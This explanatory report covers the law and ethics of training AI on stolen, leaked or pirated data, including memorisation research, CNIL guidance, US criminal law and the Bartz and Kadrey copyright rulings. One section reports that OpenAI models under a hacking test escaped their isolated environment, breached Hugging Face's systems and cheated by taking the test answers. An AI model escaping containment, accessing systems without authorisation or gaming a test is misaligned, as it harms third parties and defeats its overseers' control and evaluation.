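# Training AI on stolen or leaked data: law, research ethics and memorised personal secrets

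## What stolen and leaked training data is, and how it reaches a model

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text. Developers gather most of this text from public web pages, books and licensed archives, but some comes from hacked databases, leaked documents and pirated libraries. Developers sometimes collect stolen text knowingly, and sometimes collect it without noticing, among billions of other pages.

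*Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) defines data of illicit origin as data that someone obtained by exploiting a weakness in a computer system, that its owner disclosed by accident, or that a person with access leaked without permission. The paper reviews academic studies of cybercrime, passwords and government leaks, not AI training, but its definition carries over because it depends only on how the data got out, not on how anyone used it afterwards. *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* (Ienca and Vayena, 2021) uses the narrower category of hacked data, which requires illicit access to a computer or network. The wider definition suits AI training better because it also covers secrets (pieces of data that are harmful or valuable because few people know them) exposed without hacking, such as a working password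 that a developer pastes into a public web page.

### The main kinds

The classic example of stolen data is the password dump. Criminals break into a website, copy its table of accounts, and publish or trade the result. A copy of a hacked organisation's records is called a breach dump, and the list of passwords from the website RockYou is one of the largest and most studied.

Other breaches take whole databases. Hackers who broke into the crowdfunding site Patreon in 2015 released everything on it, including private messages, source code, email addresses and passwords. A 2016 leak from nulled.io, an underground forum, contained about 536,000 user accounts and 800,000 personal messages. Unlike a bare password list, dumps like these mix secrets with material that was already public, and the two are hard to separate later.

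Leaks of official and financial documents often start with an insider. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, who had access to US government systems, passed 700,000 documents and diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks. A dataset can also leak more than once. WikiLeaks at first shared the unredacted files only with selected journalists, but journalists then published a password they thought was temporary, and it unlocked a copy of the archive already circulating on a file-sharing network. A financial example is the Panama Papers, the internal database of the law firm Mossack Fonseca, which a source leaked to the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in 2015.

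Pirated books fit the definition only loosely. They come from shadow libraries, websites that distribute books and papers without the rights holders' permission. A buyer can scan or unlock a copy and upload it without hacking into anything. The words were never secret, so the complaint is about copying rather than exposure.

Finally, owners sometimes expose their own records and access keys by mistake, for instance by writing a working key into the code of a public web page.

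### Data that people published or scraped without consent

Much of the text in any training set is neither stolen nor leaked, even though its writers never agreed to its use. Scraping means using software to copy web pages in bulk, and a scraper that collects openly visible pages does not break into any system.

Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Conundrums*, compare data taken from two dating sites. In 2015, hackers stole the user records of Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs. A year later, two Danish graduate students scraped profiles from OkCupid and published them with usernames, ages, locations and hints of sexual preference. The students told critics that the information was already public. Waldek and colleagues think the students confused data that people can access with data that people regard as public. This seems right, and it means that scraping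 can do harm too. But the OkCupid data was scraped, not of illicit origin in the sense defined above, and it helps to keep the two terms separate.

The line between scraping data and exploiting a vulnerability is not always sharp. In 2010 a group discovered that an AT&T web service would return an iPad owner's email address to anyone who sent it the right device number, and used it to collect 114,000 addresses. The method is much like scraping, but Thomas and colleagues treat it as exploiting a vulnerability, since AT&T clearly never meant to publish the addresses.

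The Enron emails are a clearer contrast because a public body released them deliberately, in the name of the public interest, rather than a hacker or insider. On 26 March 2003 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, a US agency that was investigating the energy company Enron, posted more than 1.6 million emails from the accounts of over 150 senior Enron executives. The people who wrote the emails had not consented to their release, and most of the people mentioned in them had done nothing wrong. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Immortal Life of the Enron E-mails* (2013), the release included social security numbers and bank records, along with lunch plans, flirtations and candid assessments of job applicants. The agency took down the most sensitive material after complaints. Arguably, it had disclosed at least the social security numbers by accident.

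The Enron emails became training data almost immediately. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT bought the raw files from a government contractor for $10,000, and researchers at several institutions cleaned them for a software assistant project that later led to Apple's Siri. Computer scientists then used the emails to train systems that rank incoming mail or remind people of messages they have forgotten. The Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset* (2015) describes a version with about half a million messages from about 150 people. Its maintainers deleted some items at the request of affected employees. Zimmer (2026), in *Outlier and collapse*, traces a line from this corpus to the training sets of today's large general-purpose models. The corpus is still distributed. The undated release *Enron FERC email corpus in native PST* contains 1.2 million messages, modified to reduce the privacy risk, and lists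 benchmarks for AI agents among its possible uses.

A similar trade now takes place without any scandal or regulator involved. Forbes' *AI’s New Training Data* reports that the head of cielo24, a captioning company that was closing down, sold 13 years of its chat messages, work tickets and emails as AI training data for hundreds of thousands of dollars. The broker says it strips out personal details first, but the seller was the company, not the employees who had written the messages.

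### Three routes into a model

Researchers may deliberately choose leaked data to study passwords. A breach is close to the only source of real ones, because people behave differently when asked to invent one for a survey. PassGAN, an early password-guessing model, was trained on the RockYou list. PassGPT, a later model trained from scratch on leaked passwords, guessed roughly 20% more passwords that it had not seen before. In *PassGPT+* (2026), researchers took a model already trained on ordinary language and continued its training on passwords, on the theory that people build passwords out of words and habits the model has already learned. In all this work, the researchers study the leaked data itself and say openly where it came from.

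A company may choose illicit data because it is cheaper or quicker to get than lawful data. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described an example in its *Order on Fair Use* (2025). Anthropic, the developer of Claude, could have bought books from many sellers, but it downloaded millions of pirated copies to avoid what its chief executive called "legal/practice/business slog". The company later spent many millions of dollars buying and scanning printed books, which gives some idea of how much money it had saved by downloading pirated copies.

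Stolen or leaked data can also enter a training set without anyone choosing to include it. A web crawler is a program that follows links and saves whatever pages it finds, including forum posts that contain breach dumps. Common Crawl, a free archive built this way, is routinely used in training sets. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, found about 12,000 working keys and passwords in one month's archive.

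A developer who downloads RockYou knows roughly what it is and where it came from, but one who downloads a crawl gets billions of pages without provenance (a documented history of where data came from and who handled it). That developer may learn that the crawl contained a stolen file only when the finished model repeats part of it.

A model can also use leaked text without being trained on it. In 2025 the security company Hudson Rock launched a chatbot built from a million internal messages of Black Basta, a gang that extorted money by locking victims' computers. According to heise's *Insights into the ransomware business*, the company fed the chat logs to ChatGPT and "trained" a chatbot on them. The accounts don't make clear whether the company changed the model itself or gave an existing model a set of files to look things up in. If it used files, the operator can delete them and the model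 loses access to their contents, but removing something from a trained model is much harder because of how training works.

### How a model comes to repeat a rare string

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a number. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then shifts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. It repeats this for the rest of the corpus, which often contains trillions of tokens.

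The model's error is usually measured by its loss, −log₂(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 1 bit if p was 1/2 and about 10 bits if p was 1/1,000. Training searches for parameters that make the total loss over the training data as small as possible.

Memorisation is a model's retention of specific training text, and extraction is the recovery of that text by querying the model. For example, a training set might contain one sentence giving the capital of France and another that reads "Maria's door code is 4417". Thousands of other documents give the capital, so the model can predict the last word of the first sentence without having seen it. Other documents don't help it predict the door code. If the model can predict only that each character will be a digit, the best it can do is assign a probability of 1/10 to each possible digit, for a loss of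 about 3.3 bits per digit, or 13.3 bits for the code. Training can lower that loss only by changing the parameters so that 4417 becomes likely after those exact words. Anyone who then types those words may get the code back.

According to *TRAP* (2026), a model first learns what its examples have in common, then fits what is peculiar to each one only with further training. In the experiments, memorisation kept rising after the model had reached its best performance on unseen text, and levelled off only after about ten times as many passes through the data.

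A single appearance of the door code may leave little trace, because later text pushes the parameters in other directions. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, measured how much this depends on training conditions. They trained pairs of otherwise identical models, adding extracts from books, biographies, chat logs and test questions to the training text of one model in each pair. Each passage appeared 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, or was held back for comparison. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

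Repetition increased memorisation, but the effect depended on how often a passage was repeated relative to the size of the whole corpus, so the same number of copies produced weaker memorisation in the larger training set. Bigger models memorised passages after fewer copies. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final 1-billion-parameter model did not retain them. Passages confined to the last quarter were easier to recover than passages spread throughout training. Wei and colleagues illustrate the effect of corpus size with a password that appears once, although the text they planted was closer to a personal record, with details such as birthdays, email addresses and random identifiers.

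Studies appear to disagree about whether models memorise rare text more readily. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists rare or unique sequences among the factors that can increase memorisation, along with duplication, larger models and longer prompts. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that in a very small model trained past its capacity on English text, the documents with the rarest words were typically the most memorised. The model could reproduce one stray line of Japanese in full from a single token. *Memory Dial* (2026), however, reports that rare sequences are harder to memorise than common ones, and remained so when the researchers increased the pressure to memorise.

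Much of the disagreement probably comes from how memorisation is measured. *Memory Dial* scores the probability a model assigns to the second half of a passage, given the first half. Common text scores well partly because it is predictable even to a model that hasn't memorised the passage. The rare sequences also gained the most when the pressure rose. So a rare string needs more exposure before a model can recite it, but if the model does recite it, the match is unlikely to come from chance or general knowledge. This is a concern for leaked data because passwords and identity numbers are rare by design, and popular dumps are copied from site to site, which can give a model the repeated exposure it needs to memorise them.

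### Three separate questions

People may object to a model trained on stolen data because somebody took the data wrongly, because the developer did a further wrong by using it, or because the finished model may reveal what was in it. These problems do not always occur together, and answering one objection does not settle the others.

The person who wrongly took the data is often a stranger to those who later use it. Ienca and Vayena point out that researchers who download a public copy of a hacked dataset had no part in the hack. They add that the use still needs its own justification, because having no part in the hack does not make the research acceptable.

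The Patreon breach shows how researchers can judge the use of stolen data separately from the theft. Two researchers, Poor and Davidson, were already studying the site with data they had scraped from its public pages when the complete dump appeared online. The dump would have filled the gaps in their data, but they decided not to use it. They reasoned that using it would go against users' expectations and might legitimise the crime or lead them to read private messages by accident, and that scraping could supply what the study needed. The decision might have been harder if they had had no other way to get the same facts.

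A model may reveal private information even if its training data was obtained lawfully, because what it reveals depends on what it retained and who can query it. The agency that released the Enron emails was entitled to investigate the company, but a model trained on the first, uncleaned version could have learned employees' social security numbers. A model can also memorise text without exposing it to the public. In the Anthropic case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California assumed that the trained models had memorised books almost word for word. The writers who sued did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy, and the court noted that separate software filtered the model's inputs and outputs. The memorised text could stay out of public reach for as long as those filters worked and nobody outside the company could query the model without them.

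## Checking a dataset's origin and the law on leaked personal data

Someone who finds a dataset online can rarely trace everyone who has handled it, and regulators don't generally expect them to. CNIL, the French data protection authority, offers the most practical guidance in Europe on how much to check. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A developer who picks a dataset to train a model on is normally a controller, even if someone else collected the data.

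### CNIL's four checks

Under CNIL's *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024), whoever put a dataset online is primarily responsible for its legality. Anyone who reuses it must still make sure that its creation was not "manifestly unlawful", and CNIL's example of manifest unlawfulness is a dataset that comes from a data leak. It recommends four checks:

1. Read the dataset's description, which should state where the data came from.
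2. Find out whether the dataset is manifestly the product of a crime or other offence, and whether an authority has publicly ordered its deletion or banned its further use.
3. Look for any clear doubt about its lawfulness. The documentation should explain how the publisher collected the data, and very intrusive data with no sign of consent is a warning.
4. Look for sensitive data, such as health details or political opinions, and for data about criminal offences. Their presence doesn't rule out reuse, but it calls for further checks, such as whether the people concerned gave explicit consent or clearly made the information public themselves.

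According to CNIL's *AI system development* (2026), these checks are generally enough for reusing a public dataset to train an AI system, provided the developer follows CNIL's other recommendations. The developer should record the results, for example in a data protection impact assessment, the GDPR's written analysis of risks to people. If somebody later reports a problem with the data, perhaps after finding themselves in it, the developer has to investigate further.

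The checks are meant to catch obvious problems. CNIL does not ask a re-user to audit the publisher's compliance with every rule on privacy, copyright or business secrets, and it accepts reuse of a dataset with minor illegalities if the reuse itself meets the GDPR. An incomplete privacy notice might count as a minor illegality, though CNIL gives no examples. Data that would probably pass, according to CNIL, includes aggregated, anonymous population figures, and posts that people published on a named website, with identities masked and nothing sensitive.

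The checks work better for a dataset with a name and a description than for a web crawl. Common Crawl states its source and nobody had to commit a crime to create it, yet it contained the working keys and passwords that Leon found. A developer could reasonably conclude that the archive as a whole is not manifestly unlawful and still train on stolen pages inside it, a problem that only filtering the contents can address.

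### Concealment, and datasets bought from a broker

CNIL warns that a person who downloads or reuses a manifestly illegal dataset may commit the offence of concealment under Article 321-1 of the French Criminal Code. The offence covers knowingly holding, passing on or benefiting from something that came from a crime, even if the person doesn't hide it, much like handling stolen goods in English law. What the developer knew therefore matters, and a developer who used a file labelled as a leak would struggle to claim they didn't know its origin.

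A developer who buys data has even less excuse for not checking its origin, because a buyer can question the seller. CNIL expects at least the same four checks and recommends a contract that records the source of the data, the context in which the seller collected it, the legal basis for processing it and what the seller told the people concerned. A seller that collected the data for another purpose must also assess whether selling it for training is compatible with that purpose. A French company that sold its employees' old messages, as cielo24 did, would have to make that assessment.

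A buyer that relies on people's consent must be able to prove that they gave it, and CNIL does not accept a clause in which the seller merely promises to have obtained it. A re-user subject to the GDPR has the same duties even if the dataset was made outside Europe. It must also tell the people in the data what it plans to do with it and let them exercise their rights, which is hard to imagine with a breach dump of several million accounts.

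### Why a research purpose does not cure a leak

The GDPR treats research generously, and a university group might hope that this settles the matter. Normally, a controller that wants to reuse data it collected for something else must show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. CNIL lists the factors to weigh:

- the link between the two purposes
- the context of collection and what people could reasonably expect
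- the sensitivity of the data
- the likely consequences for the people concerned
- safeguards such as encryption

For scientific research, the law presumes compatibility, so the controller can skip this test as long as the processing otherwise complies with the GDPR and is not used to make decisions about the individuals. CNIL reads "scientific research" broadly, as work that aims to produce new knowledge in any area where the scientific method applies. A study of how people choose passwords could well qualify, but the researchers would still need a legal basis and safeguards such as anonymisation or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).

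This presumption helps a hospital that collected records to treat patients and now wants to study them. It helps a researcher who downloads a hacker's copy of the same records much less, because it covers a change of purpose and the objection here is to how the data got out. CNIL bases its ban on manifestly unlawful datasets on a separate principle, that processing must be lawful, in Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR. The presumption applies only to processing that complies with the GDPR, so a researcher who used it to defend a leaked source would be assuming compliance, which is the point in dispute.

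Read literally, CNIL's guidance sheets would stop a French laboratory from training a password model on the RockYou list. The GDPR may not apply to the list, because researchers usually use a version without usernames, and a password that identifies nobody is not personal data. But people put their names, birthdays and phone numbers into passwords, so this argument won't hold for every line of the file. The offence of concealment also doesn't depend on whether the stolen thing is personal data. However, the sheets are guidance, and a court could be more lenient towards a careful study than their wording suggests.

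Developers can't rely on the same presumption for statistics either, because CNIL limits statistical purposes to producing aggregated figures for their own sake, whereas a developer uses statistical techniques to build a model. A company that wants to turn a research dataset into a product loses the exemptions that the researchers had, and needs either anonymised data or a new purpose that passes the compatibility test.

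All of this concerns the decision to use a dataset. The European Data Protection Board has issued an opinion on a different question, whether a model already trained on unlawful data can itself be lawful.

### United States criminal law: access and intent

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR and no federal checklist for reusing datasets. Criminal liability under federal law depends mostly on how a person got the data and what they meant to do with it.

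The main hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Most of its offences, as set out in the U.S. Code, concern breaking into computers or damaging them. Someone who downloads a breach dump from a public page has not entered the hacked company's computer, so those offences don't fit. One further offence does cover credentials in other people's hands: trafficking in passwords. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Trafficking in Passwords*, a model jury instruction for federal trials in the western states, prosecutors must prove that the defendant:

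- knowingly transferred a password or similar information to someone else, or got control of it meaning to do so
- intended to defraud
- affected interstate or foreign commerce, or trafficked in a password to a computer used by or for the US government

A researcher who trains a password-guessing model on a file of leaked passwords and keeps the file to herself has not transferred it. Publishing the file with her paper would be a transfer, but prosecutors would still have to prove that she intended to defraud.

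A neighbouring statute, *Sec. 1029* of the U.S. Code, deals with fraud using "access devices", which include card numbers, codes and other means of getting money or services from an account. An unauthorised access device can be one that is lost, stolen, expired or revoked, so a dump may fall under the statute despite the common defence that it is old and its passwords no longer work. The researcher's protection is again that she doesn't intend to defraud anyone.

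### The Justice Department's advice on stolen data

The US Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020) is the fullest official account of how this law applies to second-hand data. Its advice is not legally binding and covers only federal criminal law. It is meant for security companies that monitor criminal forums and sometimes buy back their clients' stolen records. None of its scenarios involves training a model, but several are similar.

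Someone who only reads and collects what others post openly on a criminal forum runs practically no risk of federal prosecution. The risk rises if they enter the forum with stolen credentials or by exploiting a software flaw, because that is unauthorised access even when the victims are criminals. It also rises if they give forum members anything useful for a crime to win their trust. The Department recommends written rules for staff and records of what they did and why, since investigators may not be able to tell a researcher from a thief at first.

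The advice on buying stolen data distinguishes between a company's own data and other people's. Prosecutors have not typically charged companies that tried to buy back their own. If the file also contains other victims' records, a buyer who had no reason to expect them is also unlikely to face charges. The buyer should promptly set those records aside once they notice them, stop reading or using them, and contact the police or the owners. Any message to the owners should not look like a demand for money. Knowingly buying someone else's stolen data without their permission raises questions about the buyer's motive, even if no statute clearly forbids it.

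The recommended way to show innocent intent is to stop using the data, but training a model means using all of it, usually many times. A developer who trains on a known dump therefore can't claim to have followed this advice. That doesn't make the training a crime, because most of the relevant statutes still require an intent to defraud or to further another crime.

Two exceptions depend less on fraud. The first covers trade secrets, meaning commercially valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Knowingly receiving a stolen trade secret can be a crime if the recipient converts it to the benefit of anyone except the owner, and intends or knows that this will injure the owner. Training a commercial model on a competitor's leaked source code might qualify, and the competitor could also sue. The second exception is buying from a person or group under US sanctions,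 which can bring civil penalties even if the buyer didn't know who the seller was. That is a real possibility in markets where sellers use false names. A free download largely avoids this problem because it involves no payment.

### What *Bartnicki v. Vopper* leaves open

People who defend the use of leaked material in the United States often cite the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). In May 1993, during a pay dispute at a Pennsylvania school, the teachers' union's chief negotiator, Gloria Bartnicki, telephoned the union's local president from her car. They discussed a possible strike, and the president talked about going to school board members' homes "to blow off their front porches". An unidentified person illegally recorded the call. Fred Vopper, a radio host, and others made the recording public. They had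 taken no part in recording the call, but knew or had reason to know that the recording was unlawful.

Federal law prohibited disclosing the contents of such a recording. The Court held, six to three, that the First Amendment protected these disclosures anyway because the conversation was about a public issue. Privacy was a serious competing interest, and the Court called the question "novel and narrow".

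The ruling in *Bartnicki v Vopper* may be narrower than the vote suggests. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice O'Connor, wrote in a concurrence that he agreed because the broadcasters had acted lawfully up to the moment of disclosure and because the subject, a threat of physical harm, was of unusual public concern. Without those two justices, the opinion would have had four votes out of nine.

A developer who wanted to rely on the case would first have to show that training a model counts as speech. The broadcasters told the public what was on the tape, whereas the public may never see the text a model was trained on. The Court distinguished disclosing an intercepted conversation from using it, and treated the separate ban on use as a regulation of conduct. One of its examples was a company using an intercepted conversation about a rival to create a competing product. Training a commercial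 model on leaked messages looks closer to that than to a news broadcast, although the Court did not consider anything like it.

Another obstacle is that the leaked material may not be of public concern. The Panama Papers, which exposed politicians' use of offshore companies, could reasonably be said to qualify, but a breach dump is largely material of almost no public concern, such as passwords and most private forum messages. A developer who trains on the whole dump hasn't selected the few items that matter to the public. The argument would be stronger for a newsroom that built a search tool over leaked official documents to report on them, particularly if it published only what was relevant to the story. The case was about a law against disclosing intercepted conversations, so it doesn't settle copyright claims, on which courts have ruled separately.

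### When a developer's own AI agents take the data

*Bartnicki* protected people who received a recording that a stranger had made. Someone who breaks into a computer and copies the files has no such protection. Recipients and intruders are usually easy to tell apart, but it is harder when software that a company was testing broke into the computer.

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were taking a test of hacking ability and cheated by getting the answers from a Hugging Face database. OpenAI does not mention any training on the stolen data.

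On 29 September 2026 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on California's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission, or caused others to, and that it took or used data from them. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

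Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so OpenAI can't rely on that defence. The nonprofit probably still has to prove that somebody acted knowingly. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports the nonprofit's allegation that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", partly by switching off the models' cyber safeguards and setting them tasks they could not solve as intended. A court might not reach that question, because the nonprofit is not the company that was hacked and bases its claim of harm on the time and resources it diverted to responding to the incident.

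California's attorney general filed his own suit on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than the computer crime law. It alleges that OpenAI's agents also accessed other systems without authorisation, including foreign government databases of sensitive health information. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone (2026) that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

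If either theory succeeds, it will affect developers who use agents to collect training data. A developer who downloads a leaked file from a public page has received it, but if the developer's agent logs in with a stolen password and copies the same file, a court may well treat the developer as having taken it. The dataset could look identical in both cases, so the provenance record for anything an agent collected should include how the agent got access to it.

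### Public disclosure of training data

The EU and California now require some developers to disclose what they trained on. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and the websites that most of the scraped text came from. A small model built only to guess passwords is not general-purpose, so its makers would not have to publish a summary.

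California's training data transparency law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems offered to people in the state, with a few exceptions such as systems built solely for security. The developer must post a high-level summary of the datasets on its website, including their sources or owners, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material.

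Neither law determines whether a developer may use a particular dataset, and the summaries are too general to reveal one stolen file in a large crawl. The summaries are more useful for judging someone else's model, since a reader can check whether a named source is a known shadow library or leak. They also give developers a practical reason to check a dataset before training, because a team that doesn't know who owns it can't truthfully fill in the ownership line of the California summary.

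### An example: a forum database with no stated source

Suppose a developer is building an emotional-support chatbot and finds a file called "epilepsy forum, full, 210k users" on a dataset-sharing site. In the description, the uploader praises the quality of the conversations but doesn't mention where they came from. The uploader has shared no other files and doesn't give a real name.

The dataset fails the first of CNIL's checks because its source is missing. The developer can ask the uploader where the data came from and meanwhile look at the column names without reading the messages. Suppose the columns include email addresses, scrambled passwords, the IP addresses people logged in from, and private messages. A scraper that collects public pages couldn't have collected any of these, so they come from the forum's internal database. Either the operator released it or somebody copied it without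 permission. Unauthorised copying is more likely, because an operator who meant to share conversations probably wouldn't have included the passwords.

For the second check, the developer searches news reports, breach-notification services and regulators' decisions for the forum's name and finds a notice in which the operator told its members about a hack. The number of accounts in the notice matches the dataset, so the dataset is manifestly the product of an offence. Even without the notice, the columns would raise the clear doubt that the developer looks for in the third check. In the fourth check, the developer finds sensitive data on almost every line, because membership of the forum suggests that a person has epilepsy or cares for someone who does.

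If the GDPR applies, the developer should stop there. Replacing the usernames with codes or moving the project to a university wouldn't change where the file came from. In France, keeping the file after reading the notice could amount to concealment.

A developer working only under US law would have a less definite answer. Federal prosecutors would be unlikely to charge her, because she downloaded a free copy from a public page without breaking into anything and doesn't intend to defraud anyone. But state law and civil claims remain, and *Bartnicki* would be a weak defence, since strangers' private messages about their seizures are not a matter of public concern. Under the Department of Justice's advice to buyers who find other people's records, she should set the file aside and contact the forum's operator or the police. If she trained on it anyway and offered the chatbot in California,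 she would have to describe the source on her website.

The result would be different if the file held only public posts, each with its web address and collection date. It would then be scraped data, and the developer would consider the rules on scraping and the sensitivity of the posts. If the uploader turned out to be the forum's operator, the data would not be stolen, but the operator would have to show that releasing members' messages for training was compatible with running a support forum. That would be very hard for private messages about a medical condition without the members' explicit consent.

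## Pirated books and other works: what the courts have decided

The main legal problem with pirated books is copyright, which gives authors the exclusive right to copy and distribute their work. In the United States, a developer who copies a book without permission infringes that right unless an exception applies. AI companies usually rely on fair use.

In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in San Francisco ruled two days apart that training AI on pirated books was fair use. They disagreed about the earlier downloading of the books, and several later lawsuits focus on downloading of this kind.

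### The four fair use factors

Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells courts to consider four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Courts ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it gives the work a new purpose instead of replacing it.
2. The nature of the work. Copyright protects novels more strongly than factual works, and unpublished works more strongly than published ones.
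3. The amount copied, compared with both the whole work and what the new purpose requires.
4. The effect on the market for the work or on its value.

A company that claims fair use has to prove it. Judges weigh the factors together instead of counting them, and the effect on the market usually matters most.

The fair use factors apply to a particular use of a work, and a developer may copy the same book many times for different reasons. It downloads the book, stores it, makes a cleaned copy for the training set, converts that copy into tokens, and copies the tokens again during training. A judge who treats the download as a step in training will judge it by the purpose of training, which helps the developer. If the judge treats it as a separate use, the developer will need another justification, and avoiding the price of the book is a weak one.

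### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic had begun collecting books in early 2021 with Books3, a set of 196,640 pirated books. It then downloaded copies from two shadow libraries, at least five million from Library Genesis (LibGen) and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. It knew all these copies were pirated. Anthropic later became wary of training on them "for legal reasons" but kept them, and in 2024 it started buying and scanning printed books.

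On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled separately on the training, the scanning and the pirated library.

Judge Alsup found that the training was fair use and called it "spectacularly" transformative. He compared the models to a person who reads many books, remembers them and then writes something new. He considered copying whole books reasonable because a model needs billions of words. The writers argued that Claude would help people produce a flood of competing books. Alsup replied that they could say the same about teaching schoolchildren to write well, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition. The writers also argued that they were losing licence fees for AI training, but he held that the law does not entitle them to that market. Only the creative nature of the works counted against Anthropic. He stressed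 that a claim over infringing text in Claude's answers would be a different case.

Scanning the purchased books was fair use for a narrower reason. Anthropic had paid for each printed copy and destroyed it after scanning, so one copy replaced another, and the scans stayed inside the company. The change saved space and made the text searchable. The Authors Guild objects in *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* that earlier rulings, including *Hachette v. Internet Archive*, had established that converting a work to another format is not transformative. The comparison is inexact because the Internet Archive let the public download its copies and Anthropic didn't.

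Alsup ruled that keeping the pirated library was not fair use and found that every factor counted against it. Anthropic argued that training justified every copy because it had copied the books only to train models. But it had never trained on some of the books, and it kept others after deciding not to train on them again. Hundreds of engineers could open the files, and some made further copies. Alsup concluded that the company had built a general-purpose library, which other companies pay for, and that each pirated copy had replaced a sale. At the hearing, Anthropic's own lawyer had conceded that "you can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and take any textbook you want.

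Alsup also doubted that anyone could justify pirating a book they could have bought, and called such copying "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if the developer immediately used the book for training and then deleted it. But he said he did not need to decide the case on that basis, because Anthropic had kept its copies. In *anthropic ai decision on copyright fair use* (2025), the lawyer Barry Sookman therefore reads the ruling as leaving open whether downloading from a pirate site purely for training could be fair use.

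Two of the older cases that Alsup distinguished are relevant to other kinds of illicit data. In one, critics of a cult had used its training manual, which they could not have bought because only trainees under confidentiality agreements received it. A leaked company document can't be bought either, so the complaint that the developer should have paid for a copy would carry less weight. But the document would probably be unpublished, which makes fair use harder to prove under the second factor. In the other case, a search engine had copied pirated images incidentally while indexing the whole web. A developer whose crawler picks up a few pirated chapters could also argue that the copying was incidental, but one that downloads LibGen could not.

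The order left the pirated library and the resulting damages to be decided at trial. Alsup warned that buying a book after stealing it would not remove Anthropic's liability, though it might reduce the damages.

### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled on 25 June in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had first tried to license books, and discussed spending up to $100 million. It found that the right to license a book for AI training usually belonged to the author, not the publisher, and that no organisation handled such licences collectively. In spring 2023, after staff took the question to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, Meta decided to train on books it had already downloaded from LibGen. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's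 Archive, a compilation of shadow libraries.

Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative, and he applied the same reasoning to the downloads. He wrote that downloading and training were different uses, but that a court has to judge a download by its ultimate purpose. In his example, a researcher who downloads books from a shadow library to write an article about shadow libraries would almost certainly be making fair use of them. Rejecting the download as piracy would assume the answer, because the fair use test is meant to decide whether the copying was unlawful. The authors claimed that Meta had never used some of its copies for training, but they had little evidence. Meta had used its earliest LibGen download to find out whether the books made good training data, and Chhabria thought that was a reasonable first step.

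Meta went further and argued that the source of the books was irrelevant. Chhabria rejected this, partly because the source could bear on whether Meta had acted in bad faith. Courts disagree about whether bad faith affects fair use at all, and he thought it shouldn't matter much, because a copier's motives don't change whether the copy replaces the original. He took more seriously the possibility that Meta had helped the shadow libraries. If they had earned advertising money from Meta's visits, for example, Meta would have supported other people's piracy, which would count against it under both the first and fourth fair use factors.

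The way Meta downloaded the books raised a similar concern. It used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which a program collects small pieces of a file from many other users' computers. By default, the program also uploads pieces to other users during and after the download. A Meta engineer wrote a script to stop uploads after a download had finished, but apparently not during it. Chhabria found no evidence that Meta had strengthened the network that the libraries depended on. According to the authors' own source, books make up less than 1% of the material that people share by torrent.

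His reasoning on market harm was much less favourable to AI companies. The authors relied mainly on two arguments that he called "clear losers". They said that Llama could reproduce their books, but neither side's expert had made it produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of them. They also said that they had lost licence fees, but Chhabria, like Alsup, refused to count that loss. Any copyright owner can claim to have lost the fee for the use in dispute, so counting it would decide every case in the owner's favour.

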